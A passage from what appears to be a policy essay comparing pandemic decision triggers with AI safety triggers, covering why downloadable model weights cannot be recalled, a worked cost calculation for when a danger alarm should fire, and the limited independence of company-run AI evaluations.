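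Governments could also correct many of their mistakes. New York reopened its schools, and Lombardy's shops were closed for a week. But a developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone with a copy can keep running it. Anthropic could withdraw Mythos and Fable in June 2026 because customers used them through the company's own service.

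This difference changes when a trigger should fire. Bilinski and colleagues calculate the net loss from a missed alarm as αD − S, where D is the harm, α is the share of the harm that a response would prevent, and S is the loss caused by responding. Suppose D is 100, and S is 5 whether or not the model is dangerous. If withholding the weights would prevent 90% of the harm, the net loss from a missed alarm is 85, and the rule should fire whenever the chance of danger is above 5.6%. Once the weights are public, a response might prevent only 5% of the harm. The net loss from a missed alarm is then zero, because responding would cause as much loss as it prevented. A trigger for downloadable models is therefore useful only before release, and it should be more sensitive than one for models that a company can switch off.

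AI measurements are also often less independent. Italian regions supplied their own case data, but a national institute chose the method and calculated Rt. An AI company often builds the test, decides what result would be dangerous and interprets the outcome, or pays someone else to. Painter worries that companies could publish many evaluations that no qualified outsider reads, and wants much more outside review. Publicly funded testers could provide it, if the law lets them publish what they find.
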